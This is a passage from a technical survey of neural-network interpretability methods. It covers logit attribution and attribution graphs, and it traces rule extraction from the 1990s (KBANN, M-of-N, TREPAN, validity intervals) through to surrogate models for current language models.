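The average margin on prompts with twelve examples was 0.68, which makes the correct label about twice as likely as the other. The attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 of this, and those in the nine layers before them contributed 0.14. But the earlier heads had a large indirect effect. The researchers changed an example so that it supported the other label, then transferred the resulting outputs of just twenty of these heads into the original run. This reproduced 60 per cent of the change in the margin. These heads collect the label information, and later heads and MLPs pass much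 of it on. Direct attribution assigns the contribution to the last component that writes the answer, so the researchers also needed interventions to find out where the answer came from.

The margin also reintroduces Sanger's target sign. It always compares the correct label with the wrong one, so a positive contribution means that a component helps produce the right answer, whichever label that is. This is useful for studying which components help, but it could hide components that simply favour "foo" over "bar", just as the target sign hid the difference between the spirals.

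A component can be assigned a large contribution that later components erase. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in a four-layer transformer. One attention head in the first layer wrote a vector to the residual stream, and six heads in the third layer removed about 90 per cent of it. When they subtracted the first-layer head's output from what the six heads copied, the six heads stopped removing it.

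Dao and colleagues then chose four prompts on which the first head seemed to favour the correct next word. One ended "either on the top or on the", and the model predicted "bottom". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text did not change its contribution, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. The part of the six heads' contributions that depended on the first head was negatively correlated with the first head's contribution (r = −0.72). Direct attribution therefore assigns a large positive contribution to one head and large negative contributions to the others, even though these effects mostly cancel out. PCA on the covariances might reveal such a pair, because the two contributions move in opposite directions, but ranking components individually does not.

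The papers on direct logit attribution do not trace it to Sanger. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) credits the idea to the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) and to Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2021). Dao and colleagues cite nothing published before 2021.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, apply the product of activation and weight to intermediate steps as well as to the output. They first train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the MLPs' outputs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then draw a graph for a single prompt, in which the connection from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

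A = aₛ · wₛₜ

The weight wₛₜ adds up all the direct routes from one feature to the other, including those through attention heads, so it usually does not correspond to a single connection in the model. To make these routes linear, the researchers fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values for that prompt. They also add correction terms for the transcoder's errors. Each feature's total input is then exactly the sum of its incoming contributions, as it was for an output unit in the reading network.

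One graph shows how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for outputting each word's first letter in the right position, and these activate a feature for outputting "DAG". Direct logit attribution would show only the last step.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried using the weights without the activations, but found that interference between features often made the weights harder to interpret than the graphs. Anyone who compared a weight diagram with a table of contributions in the 1990s would have recognized this difficulty.

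A graph can still differ from the model's real mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, without corrections, the resulting model chose the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. The corrections make the outputs match on the prompt being studied, but the two models can still work differently. The researchers therefore changed features in the original model and found that the effects generally agreed with the graph, with some deviations.

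Holding the attention patterns fixed also means a graph shows what information moved between words but not why. A 2025 follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, addresses this gap. Ameisen and colleagues say the core of their method is essentially the same as that of Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues, who had worked with transcoders shortly before.

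### Sparse autoencoders on contributions

The modern method most similar to that of the Shultz papers is CODEC (contribution decomposition). In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculate the contributions of hidden units and then use an SAE to look for groups of units that act together. Shultz and his colleagues used PCA for this second step.

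Melander and colleagues' main example is ResNet-50, an image classifier with many layers, so most hidden units have no weight leading directly to an output. The simplest substitute for that weight is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. For a unit in the last hidden layer, the gradient of an output's total input is just the output weight, so multiplying it by the activation gives Sanger's product without the target sign. Because gradients at a single point can be noisy, Melander and colleagues average them over ten steps between a baseline and the actual activation. They then add up the results for each channel, a set of units that detect the same feature in different parts of the image.

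Like Sanger, they faced a three-dimensional array, in this case images by units by 1,000 possible classes. They avoided it by calculating contributions only to each image's highest-scoring class. The SAE then learned recurring patterns of contributions, or modes, from 50,000 images. It doesn't standardize the contributions, so the weights affect the modes it learns, as they affected the results in the covariance version of Shultz and colleagues.

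The modes learned from contributions matched image classes more closely than those learned from activations, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues stress that the SAE had no class labels, but information about the class still enters because each image's contributions depend on the gradient of the class the network chose. The same activations in the last hidden layer would give different contributions to "panda" and "violin" because the output weights differ. NETtalk's designers had similarly built vowels and consonants into the output code.

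Removing channels is a better test. Melander and colleagues used the two modes that best matched the class "black widow" to select 2 per cent of the channels. Removing these channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, they needed to remove fewer channels when they chose them by contributions than by activations. The Shultz papers had proposed this kind of experiment. Choosing by contributions also worked better than choosing by activations in a vision transformer, although removing channels was less effective there overall.

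Melander and colleagues kept only positive contributions when they learned the modes. The modes therefore omit channels that work by suppressing an output, although the researchers' own measurements show that channels can have strong negative effects.

Melander and colleagues cite a 1988 paper by Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski, who trained a network to work out the shape of a surface from its shading. The paper distinguishes a unit's receptive field, the inputs that drive it, from its projective field, the effects it has on later units. CODEC defines a contribution as the combination of the two. Melander and colleagues do not cite Sanger, Shultz, Elman or Bullinaria.

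## Reading if-then rules from units and their weights

Contributions are much easier to read if every activation is 0 or 1, because each contribution is then either zero or the whole weight. Each unit is then a yes-or-no test that a person can write as an if-then rule. Beginning in 1988, researchers used this simplification to convert trained networks into lists of rules. They treated the individual units as the network's parts, each with a set of conditions for turning on.

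El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that research on rule extraction flourished in the 1990s, then declined, and has recently revived. They call methods decompositional if they extract rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine these into rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs. Other methods ignore the units and learn rules by querying the network and using its outputs.

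### Searching for sufficient conditions

A unit's threshold is the total that its incoming signals must exceed for it to come on. (It is the bias with its sign reversed.) Suppose that inputs A, B and C each have a weight of 2, input D has a weight of −2, and the threshold is 3. If A and B are on and D is off, the total is at least 4, whatever C does. If A, B and C are all on, the total is at least 4 even when D is on too. Four rules cover every case in which the unit comes on:

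- A and B are on, and D is off.
- A and C are on, and D is off.
- B and C are on, and D is off.
- A, B and C are on.

Subset search finds such rules mechanically. Because activations are never negative, an input with a positive weight can help the total exceed the threshold only by being on, and one with a negative weight only by being off. The search looks first for single conditions that guarantee a total above the threshold, then for pairs, then for sets of three, and so on. Finally, it deletes redundant rules, such as "A, B and C are on, and D is off", which the last rule above already covers.

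The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so twenty inputs have about a million subsets and thirty have about a billion. Even a search that finishes can produce a list of rules too long to read. A unit that comes on when at least 10 of 20 equally weighted inputs are on needs 184,756 rules of this kind.

Researchers therefore restricted the search. Saito and Nakano, who published the first such method in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that this still produced more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs. A fixed limit on conditions also fails when a problem needs longer rules. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of rules in their own version of subset search, and settled for about 300 per network, although a closer match would have required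 many more.

They noticed that many of these rules could be combined into a simpler statement. The four rules above are equivalent to "at least three of these four conditions hold: A is on, B is on, C is on, D is off". This is an M-of-N rule, with M = 3 and N = 4. If M equals N, all the conditions must hold, and if M is 1, any one of them is enough.

### Networks built from rules

Towell and Shavlik designed their method for networks that began as rules. Their program KBANN (short for knowledge-based artificial neural networks) starts from what experts already believe about a problem, even if some of it is wrong. An example in their earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, has four rules:

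- A if B and C
- B if not H
- B if G and not F
- C if I and J

KBANN creates a unit for each letter and an extra hidden unit for each of the two rules for B. Each condition becomes a strong connection, with a negative weight if the condition contains "not". The unit for A could have weights of 4 from B and C and a threshold of 6, so it activates only when both are active. KBANN then adds weak connections that aren't in the rules, in case the experts left something out. At first the network gives the same answers as the rules. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples.

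This makes extraction easier in two ways. Each hidden unit that stands for a term in the rules starts with a name, so a rule about it can mean something to an expert. The strong connections into a unit also start with similar weights, which tend to stay in loose groups after training.

### The M-of-N method

Consider a unit with six inputs, A to F, whose weights are 6.1, 6.0, 5.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Its threshold is 10. Towell and Shavlik's method converts it into a rule in six steps:

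1. Cluster the weights. Merge the closest groups repeatedly, and stop when no two groups are closer than 0.25. This gives one group with 6.1, 6.0 and 5.9 and another with 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group. A, B and C now have weights of 6.0, and D, E and F have weights of 1.0.
3. Drop any group that cannot matter. D, E and F add at most 3. With one of A, B and C on, the total can only reach 9, which is too low, and with two on it is already 12. D, E and F therefore never change the answer.
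4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, because the first three steps may have changed when some units come on. This unit can keep its threshold of 10.
5. Write a rule with weights: the unit comes on if 6.0 × (the number of A, B and C that are on) is greater than 10.
6. Simplify the rule, if possible, by removing the weights: the unit comes on if at least two of A, B and C are on.

Subset search would test up to 64 subsets of these inputs and return three rules, one for each pair of A, B and C. The M-of-N method treats inputs in the same group as interchangeable, so it only has to check how many are on. Towell and Shavlik estimate that its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections to each unit, while that of subset search grows exponentially.

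If the threshold were 8.5, the weak inputs would matter, because one strong input and all three weak ones add up to 9. Step 6 would then produce two rules: "at least two of A, B and C" and "at least one of A, B and C, together with D, E and F". If removing the weights would take more than five rules, the method keeps the weighted version.

In Step 3, the program also switches off each group in turn for every training example, and drops the group if this never changes whether the unit comes on. This test is riskier because it also drops any group that matters only for inputs outside the training set.

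### Promoters and splice junctions

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology. The first was to distinguish 53 promoters from 53 other DNA sequences, each 57 letters long. A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where an enzyme binds to begin reading a gene. The network had four input units for each position, one for each DNA letter, or 228 in all. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when making a protein.

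| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used | 106 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy of the experts' rules before training | 50% | 61% |
| Rules from subset search | 322 | 364 |
| Total conditions in those rules | 1,582 | 1,072 |

The experts' rules were so strict that they did not recognize a single promoter, and they classified 50 per cent of the sequences correctly only because half were not promoters. The M-of-N rules extracted after training were about as accurate as the networks on new sequences in both problems, with no statistically significant difference. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were also significantly more accurate than the rules from subset search and from three programs that learned or revised rules without a neural network. On splice junctions, two of those programs did as well as the M-of-N rules, and the third could not handle the problem.

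The M-of-N method also produced far fewer rules. It extracted nine from a network trained on all 106 promoter examples, compared with 14 in the experts' original set. A shortened set of about 40 subset rules from the same network was only 75 per cent accurate.

The nine rules omitted the entire part of the experts' theory about the twist of the DNA molecule. Programs that worked without a network also dropped or rarely used this part, so the omission probably reflects the data more than the extraction method. The rules that remained concerned two binding sites, and most accepted imperfect matches where the experts had required every letter to match.

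The rules were not always easy to read. One rule for a binding site requires at least two of three letters (C, A and T, each at a particular position) and rejects certain other letters at the same positions. A reader has to work through the combinations to see that the A is compulsory, that the C can only be replaced by a T and the T only by an A, and that at most one of these replacements is allowed. Towell and Shavlik called the rules "somewhat murky", but still much clearer than a network with 3,000 connections.

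Promoters may have suited the method unusually well because the enzyme binds if enough chemical bonds form at several possible places, which is an M-of-N condition. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu (1995) reported that rules from backpropagation networks could match decision trees in accuracy, number of rules and conditions per rule.

Artificial problems gave a stricter test because the correct rules were known. In one, an example belonged to the class if exactly two of six conditions held. Writing this with "and" alone takes 15 rules of six conditions each, but it needs only two M-of-N conditions, one requiring at least two of the six to hold and the other ruling out three or more. Towell and Shavlik started networks from 15 corrupted versions of the rule. Seven networks could not learn their training examples because the wrong starting rules had trapped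 them in a poor solution. Whenever the M-of-N method learned the concept, it extracted exactly the right rules.

Rules that classify well can still describe the network poorly. When a DNA network classified a training example correctly, the M-of-N rules matched its output at least 95 per cent of the time, but when it made a mistake, they matched only 10 per cent of the time on promoters and 31 per cent on splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik argued that extraction removes weak connections that had fitted accidents of the training data. Removing them helps produce a good classifier but doesn't help explain why the network fails.

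### What the method takes for granted

The method assumes that units are almost fully on or off. The six-input unit shows how this can fail. With A, D, E and F on, its total is 9.1, or 0.9 below the threshold, and the ordinary sigmoid gives an activation of 0.29. Under the rule, the unit is off, but it would send 1.7 instead of 0 to a later unit through a connection with a weight of 6. Towell and Shavlik made the sigmoid at least five times steeper when they retrained the biases, which would reduce 0.29 to 0.01, but the rules they extracted then described a modified network. In the eight-input copying network of Rumelhart and colleagues, where activations of 0.5 carried information, rounding would have given different inputs the same code.

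Thrun avoided this assumption with validity intervals, which are ranges of possible activations, not necessarily close to 0 or 1, that a program passes through the network. If A and B are each between 0.9 and 1 and the other inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, the six-input unit's total is at least 10.89, so its activation is at least 0.71. Duch writes in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* that the method produces many rules that are too specific.

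Weights must also fall into groups, which backpropagation alone does not ensure. In the symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues, no two weights into the first hidden unit are within 0.25 of each other, so clustering would not simplify anything. Subset search would describe the unit exactly with seven rules, such as "the first input is on and the last is off". But the list would not show the doubling of the weights, which explains how the network detects symmetry. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that networks with random starting weights violate their assumptions.

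Finally, each hidden unit has to keep its original meaning, or its name becomes misleading. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable. But if the experts' rules lacked a concept that the task required, training could change an existing unit to represent it. The method's success is limited evidence that networks divide into readable parts, because KBANN had put those parts there before training.

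### Why short rules are hard to find

A better search algorithm could not remove the difficulty altogether. Golea (1996) showed in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning them directly from data. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

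Finding the shortest rules for a network is hard because a program that always found them could solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. A logical formula such as "(A or B) and (C or not A)" can be turned into a network with one hidden unit for each bracket and an output unit that comes on only if all the hidden units are on. The shortest description of this network is "never comes on" exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Checking a proposed rule can be hard for the same reason, and *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) analyses that task.

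For a single unit and a single input pattern, the shortest sufficient condition is easy to find by fixing the inputs that favour the unit's answer, starting with the largest weights, until the others can no longer reverse it. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a small set of input values that determines a whole network's answer is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer, the kind from which most researchers extracted rules in the 1990s.

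They mainly study circuits, subsets of a network's units that reproduce some of its behaviour. Finding a circuit below a given size that gives the network's answer for one input is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the circuit must match the network on every input, the problem falls in a class that researchers believe is harder still. The difficulty remains for shallow networks and under the standard kinds of approximation.

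An easier goal is to find a working circuit with at least one unit whose removal would break it. One can do this by removing units one at a time until the answer changes, then restoring the last one removed. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary units. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods often find circuits of this kind, which would explain why those circuits can be larger than necessary and fail on new inputs.

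These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may have structure that makes the search easier. KBANN networks had such structure by design. Adolfi and colleagues accept that ordinary networks might have it too, but think the experimental evidence so far suggests they don't.

Whether a rule is short also depends on the notation. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) extracts M-of-N rules from image networks and balances their error against their complexity, which it measures by writing each rule out with "and" and "or". The rule "at least 10 of these 20" can be read in one line, but it contains more than 1.8 million conditions when written out this way.

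### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, returned to rule extraction with features in place of units. They cite a 1995 survey of the earlier methods. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small, then looked for rules that predict when each SAE feature is active.

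An attention head gives every earlier position in the text a share of its attention, then adds up information from those positions in proportion. Leaving out the SAE's errors, the activation of an output feature at position t is

max(0, Σᵢ aₜᵢ Σₖ fₖᵢ vₖ)

where aₜᵢ is the share of attention that position i receives, fₖᵢ is the activation of input feature k there, and vₖ is a fixed weight from that input feature to the output feature. Each term is a contribution, scaled by attention. The attention shares depend in turn on pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position.

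Friedman and colleagues describe three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates the feature when one word follows another at any distance, such as "then" after "If".
- An absence rule suppresses the feature when a distracting word is present.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times.

The 24,576 input features form about 600 million possible pairs, so the researchers restricted the search, as researchers did in the 1990s. They took the 100 input features with the largest weights to the output feature, paired each with the 100 features that directed the most attention to it, and ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. The final description predicts that the output feature is active if any of the chosen pairs is present, which is a 1-of-N rule.

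About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, but they matched less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared each feature's strongest examples with random text in which the feature was inactive. It included few near misses, as Friedman and colleagues point out. They also reduced each activation to on or off, which discarded the same kind of information as the earlier methods did.

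Absence rules show that weights alone can mislead. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but not if "twitter" also appears. The weight from "twitter" to the feature is only −0.007, against 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" would look irrelevant in a list of weights. It suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". More than a quarter of first-layer features had a distractor of this kind. When the researchers added distracting words to the start of a text, the features' average activation fell, and fell further with each additional copy.

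In the first layer, input features correspond to particular words, so the rules are readable without names like KBANN's. In later layers, the conditions are features that themselves need explaining, and Friedman and colleagues' rules do not cover the MLPs in between.

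## Learning rules by querying the whole network

A program can also extract rules without reading the network's weights. A trained network produces an output for any input, so the program can collect as many outputs as it needs and learn rules from them, much as it would from ordinary data. Researchers who work this way treat the network as a whole and divide the space of inputs into regions where the network gives the same output.

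Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, introduced the classification that most later reviews have used. Besides decompositional methods, such as the M-of-N method, it has two other classes. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and relate its inputs directly to its outputs. Eclectic methods examine the units but still produce rules that go straight from inputs to outputs. The survey also set four criteria for judging the rules:

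- Accuracy is the share of new examples that the rules classify correctly.
- Fidelity is the share of examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer.
- Consistency is high if rules from separately trained networks classify new examples alike.
- Comprehensibility usually means the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

None of the four criteria measures whether the rules follow the same steps as the network. Even consistency depends only on the classifications the rules produce, so two very different lists of rules can satisfy it. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) extended the taxonomy of extraction methods to recurrent networks and called for a common theory for what had been "a disparate collection of empirical results".

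### Growing a tree from queries

Searching for rules is harder for a whole network than for one unit. For one unit, the sign of each weight determines whether a rule can require that input to be on or off. A rule either includes the input in that form or ignores it, so n inputs give 2ⁿ possible rules. In a whole network, an input can help in one context and hinder in another. Craven and Shavlik point out in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* that a rule can then require the input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, which gives 3ⁿ possible rules. For 20 inputs, that is about 3.5 billion rules instead of about a million.

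Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, the co-developer of the M-of-N method, avoided this search. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, they treated extraction as a learning problem, with the network supplying the labels. Their best-known program of this kind is TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each leaf names a class.

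Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data. If each test splits 303 patients evenly, only about 19 remain at each node after four tests, and the program has to choose the next test from those. TREPAN can generate more examples and have the network label them. It works in six steps:

1. Run the training examples through the network and replace their labels with the network's answers.
2. Pick the node where a new test could improve fidelity most. The score is the fraction of inputs that reach the node, multiplied by one minus the fidelity there. A node that receives 40 per cent of inputs with a fidelity of 0.95 scores 0.02. One that receives 10 per cent with a fidelity of 0.70 scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.
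3. If fewer than a set number of examples reach that node (1,000 in the experiments), create artificial ones. Draw each feature at random from its distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the node, and let the network label the result.
4. Find the single-feature test that best separates the classes. Then try to improve it by adding conditions one at a time, which turns it into an M-of-N test. Each addition either leaves M unchanged or raises it by one.
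5. Query the network about each new branch. The branch becomes a leaf if there is at most a 5 per cent chance that its commonest answer covers less than 95 per cent of inputs.
6. Stop when no nodes are left to expand or the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 tests.

Step 3 draws each feature separately, ignoring which values occur together, so with medical data TREPAN could create a record of a pregnant man. The network will still classify this record, and the tree may waste tests describing that classification. A later version fits a new model of the data at each node, which should reduce the problem. The program also avoids reusing a feature in several M-of-N tests on one path, because finding an input that passes them all could become a hard satisfiability problem.

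### How TREPAN's trees compared

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters, finding the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns directly from the data.

| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein-coding DNA | Voting |
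|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Tests in TREPAN tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Tests in C4.5 tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant except on promoters. They also beat the trees of ID2-of-3, which learns M-of-N tests directly from the data, so the form of the tests cannot explain the advantage. It must have come from the network's labels, the extra queries or both, and the experiment did not separate the two. Löfström and Johansson note that many other studies found extracted models more accurate than readable models trained directly on the data. However, Craven and Shavlik deliberately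 chose problems on which networks did better than trees, and on other problems a network has little extra accuracy to transfer.

Comparing tree sizes understates the complexity of TREPAN's trees, because a single M-of-N test can list several features. When every listed feature is counted, TREPAN's promoter trees averaged 23.8 features, against 11.2 for C4.5. *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* later reported 105.5 and 7.0 for promoters. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees still listed far fewer features, with 70.5 against 153.3.

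The fidelity figures are also hard to interpret without a baseline. On protein-coding DNA, the network was right 94.1 per cent of the time and C4.5 90.3 per cent, so they must have agreed on at least 84.4 per cent of examples because both were usually right. They could have agreed on up to 96.2 per cent, which is more than TREPAN's fidelity of 92.4 per cent. Craven and Shavlik gave fidelity only for TREPAN's trees, so it's unclear how much of that fidelity came from imitating the network.

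### Proving a rule with ranges of activation

Sampling can miss a small region where the network behaves differently. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, aimed for proof instead. His validity interval analysis tests a rule by assuming that some input breaks it and looking for a contradiction:

1. Give each input the range that the rule allows, or the full range from 0 to 1 if the rule doesn't mention it. Give the output the range that would break the rule.
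2. Work forward through the layers, calculating which activations are possible given the ranges before them.
3. Work backward, removing activations that are incompatible with the ranges after them.
4. Repeat. If the ranges contradict each other, no input can break the rule, so it is true of the network. If they stop shrinking first, the test is inconclusive.

The same procedure can refute a rule by proving that the network gives the opposite answer for every input the rule covers. Within each layer, it uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear limits.

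A network with one input x, between 0 and 1, shows why the backward step matters. Its two hidden units have activations P = σ(10x − 5) and Q = σ(5 − 10x), and its output unit comes on if P + Q exceeds 0.5. P and Q always add up to 1, so the output is always on. But the forward step shows only that each is between 0.007 and 0.993, which would allow a sum close to zero. Stephen Gallant's earlier method, which only works forward, therefore could not confirm that the output is always on.

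Now suppose P + Q is at most 0.5. Since P and Q are each at least 0.007, neither can exceed 0.493. This requires x to be below 0.498 for P and above 0.502 for Q. No x satisfies both conditions, which proves the rule.

The method can still miss true rules. If the network had a second input with its own pair of hidden units, and the output came on when all four activations added up to more than 1.5, the output would always be on, because the activations always add up to 2. But the method could not prove this. Any one activation could be 0.993 with the sum still below 1.5 if the other three were near zero, so the method could not narrow any of the ranges. It handles each layer of weights separately and loses the information that P falls when Q rises. Thrun acknowledged that this made the ranges wider than necessary.

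Thrun tried the method on a network with five hidden units that had learned to calculate the position of a robot arm from its joint angles. In some positions the arm would hit the table. The program started from a random position and widened the range of each angle for as long as it could prove that every position in the range was safe, or that every one was unsafe. One rule was impressively general: if the second joint is at 90.5 degrees or less and the third at 27.3 degrees or less, the arm is safe, whatever the other three joints do. It covered 17.1 per cent of all positions. Later rules covered far less:

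| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each rule covers a box, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite list of rules can cover the space completely. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that every network had an accurate and compact set of rules.

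Validity interval analysis is hard to place in the 1995 classification. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) lists it as pedagogical, presumably because its rules relate inputs directly to outputs. But it uses every weight in the network, which makes it eclectic by El Mekkaoui and colleagues' definitions.

### The same answers by different steps

A description can match every output of a network and still be wrong about how the network works. Consider the XOR network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained, with inputs A and B. This decision tree gives the right answer for all four inputs:

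- If A is off, answer "yes" if B is on and "no" if it is off.
- If A is on, answer "no" if B is on and "yes" if it is off.

The tree matches the network on every possible on-off input, so its fidelity is 100 per cent. Yet the network does not test A before B, as the tree does. Its hidden unit comes on when both inputs are off, while the one in the researchers' hand-drawn network comes on when both are on. No program that only queries these two networks can tell them apart, because they give the same outputs.

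Removing the hidden unit distinguishes the two networks, because the trained one would then go wrong when both inputs are off and the hand-drawn one when both are on. Neither failure can be predicted from the tree.

The same gap exists for much larger models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts a collection of decision trees that vote on each answer into a single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input. The single tree has perfect fidelity, but it doesn't show that the original model reached its answers by voting.

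Looking inside a network, for example by changing its activations, can rule out some explanations that queries cannot, but it does not guarantee a unique one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR. The networks were small enough to check every subset of units. Many subsets computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single subset could have several consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms by changing activations and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed with perfect scores, each in several places in the network.

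### Fidelity or accuracy

Fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network makes a mistake. The rules can copy the mistake, which lowers their accuracy, or correct it, which lowers their fidelity. Zhou argued that researchers had confused two goals. If they want an accurate classifier that people can read, the network is only a means to it, and they should ignore fidelity. If they want to understand the network, they should ignore accuracy, and rules more accurate than the network are a bad sign because they must disagree with it somewhere.

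TREPAN's results illustrate the conflict. On promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4 per cent of sequences, the tree was wrong on 12.4 per cent, and they disagreed on 14.3 per cent. With only two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so both must have been wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2, or about 3.8 per cent. The tree therefore reproduced only about 40 per cent of the network's mistakes, compared with 83 per cent on the voting data. The promoter tree may be a useful classifier, but like Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules, it is a poor guide to why the network fails.

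High fidelity to a network does not guarantee accuracy on the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model to the network's predictions and another directly to the data. The first explained 92 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67 per cent of the variation in real costs, while the second explained 78 per cent of the variation in costs. The gap between the two linear models is puzzlingly large. If all the scores came from one large sample, about 85 per cent of the network's remaining error would be a linear function of the inputs, and a simple correction would raise the share of cost variation the network explains from 87 to 98 per cent.

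Eshbaugh's test on California house prices is more convincing. A linear model imitated a network trained on middle-income areas, with a fidelity of about 0.65 both in those areas and in the richest tenth. Although fidelity was about the same, the linear model's typical error went from 0.20 larger than the network's in the middle-income areas to 0.09 smaller in the richest, because the network was much less accurate there.

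### Why rule extraction spread little

In *Rule Extraction* (1999), Craven and Shavlik wrote that after nearly a decade of active research, rule extraction had not had the impact it should have. They blamed this partly on issues that researchers commonly overlooked. Their earlier papers had criticized the limited range and poor scaling of existing methods. Many methods required a special architecture or training procedure, so they were no use to someone who already had a trained network. Others accepted ordinary networks but produced far too many rules to read.

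Craven and Shavlik noted that people who analysed large databases seldom used neural networks, because the networks were slow to train and hard to understand. Rule extraction addressed only the second problem. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the field later declined because interest in neural networks fell.

TREPAN needed only answers to queries, so it could be applied to any classifier. Researchers now use the term surrogate model for a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* lists TREPAN among the early examples and suggests replacing TREPAN's step-by-step tree growth with programs that find the best possible tree of a given size, using the complex model's answers as labels.

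### Surrogates for current models

Researchers who cannot inspect the inside of a commercial language model sometimes study an open one instead. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used eleven models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini, to test whether this is safe. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each favoured one answer. Then they removed one sentence at a time and measured how much this preference changed. For a typical pair of models, one model's preferences accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences on one model accounted for only 45 per cent of the variation in the effects on the other. The models often agreed on the answer while depending on different sentences.

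Some of the agreement on answers came from both models being right, as it may have with TREPAN and C4.5. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o agreed on 66 per cent of answers over all questions, but on only 42 and 35 per cent within the two groups when Chlenski and colleagues grouped the questions by correct answer. When both models answered correctly, the gap between the two kinds of agreement could reverse.

Internal similarity was no better as a guide. The open models' attention patterns matched closely, with a median of about 90 per cent, but accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in what happened when a sentence was removed. Two models can therefore have similar attention patterns and still depend on different parts of the input.

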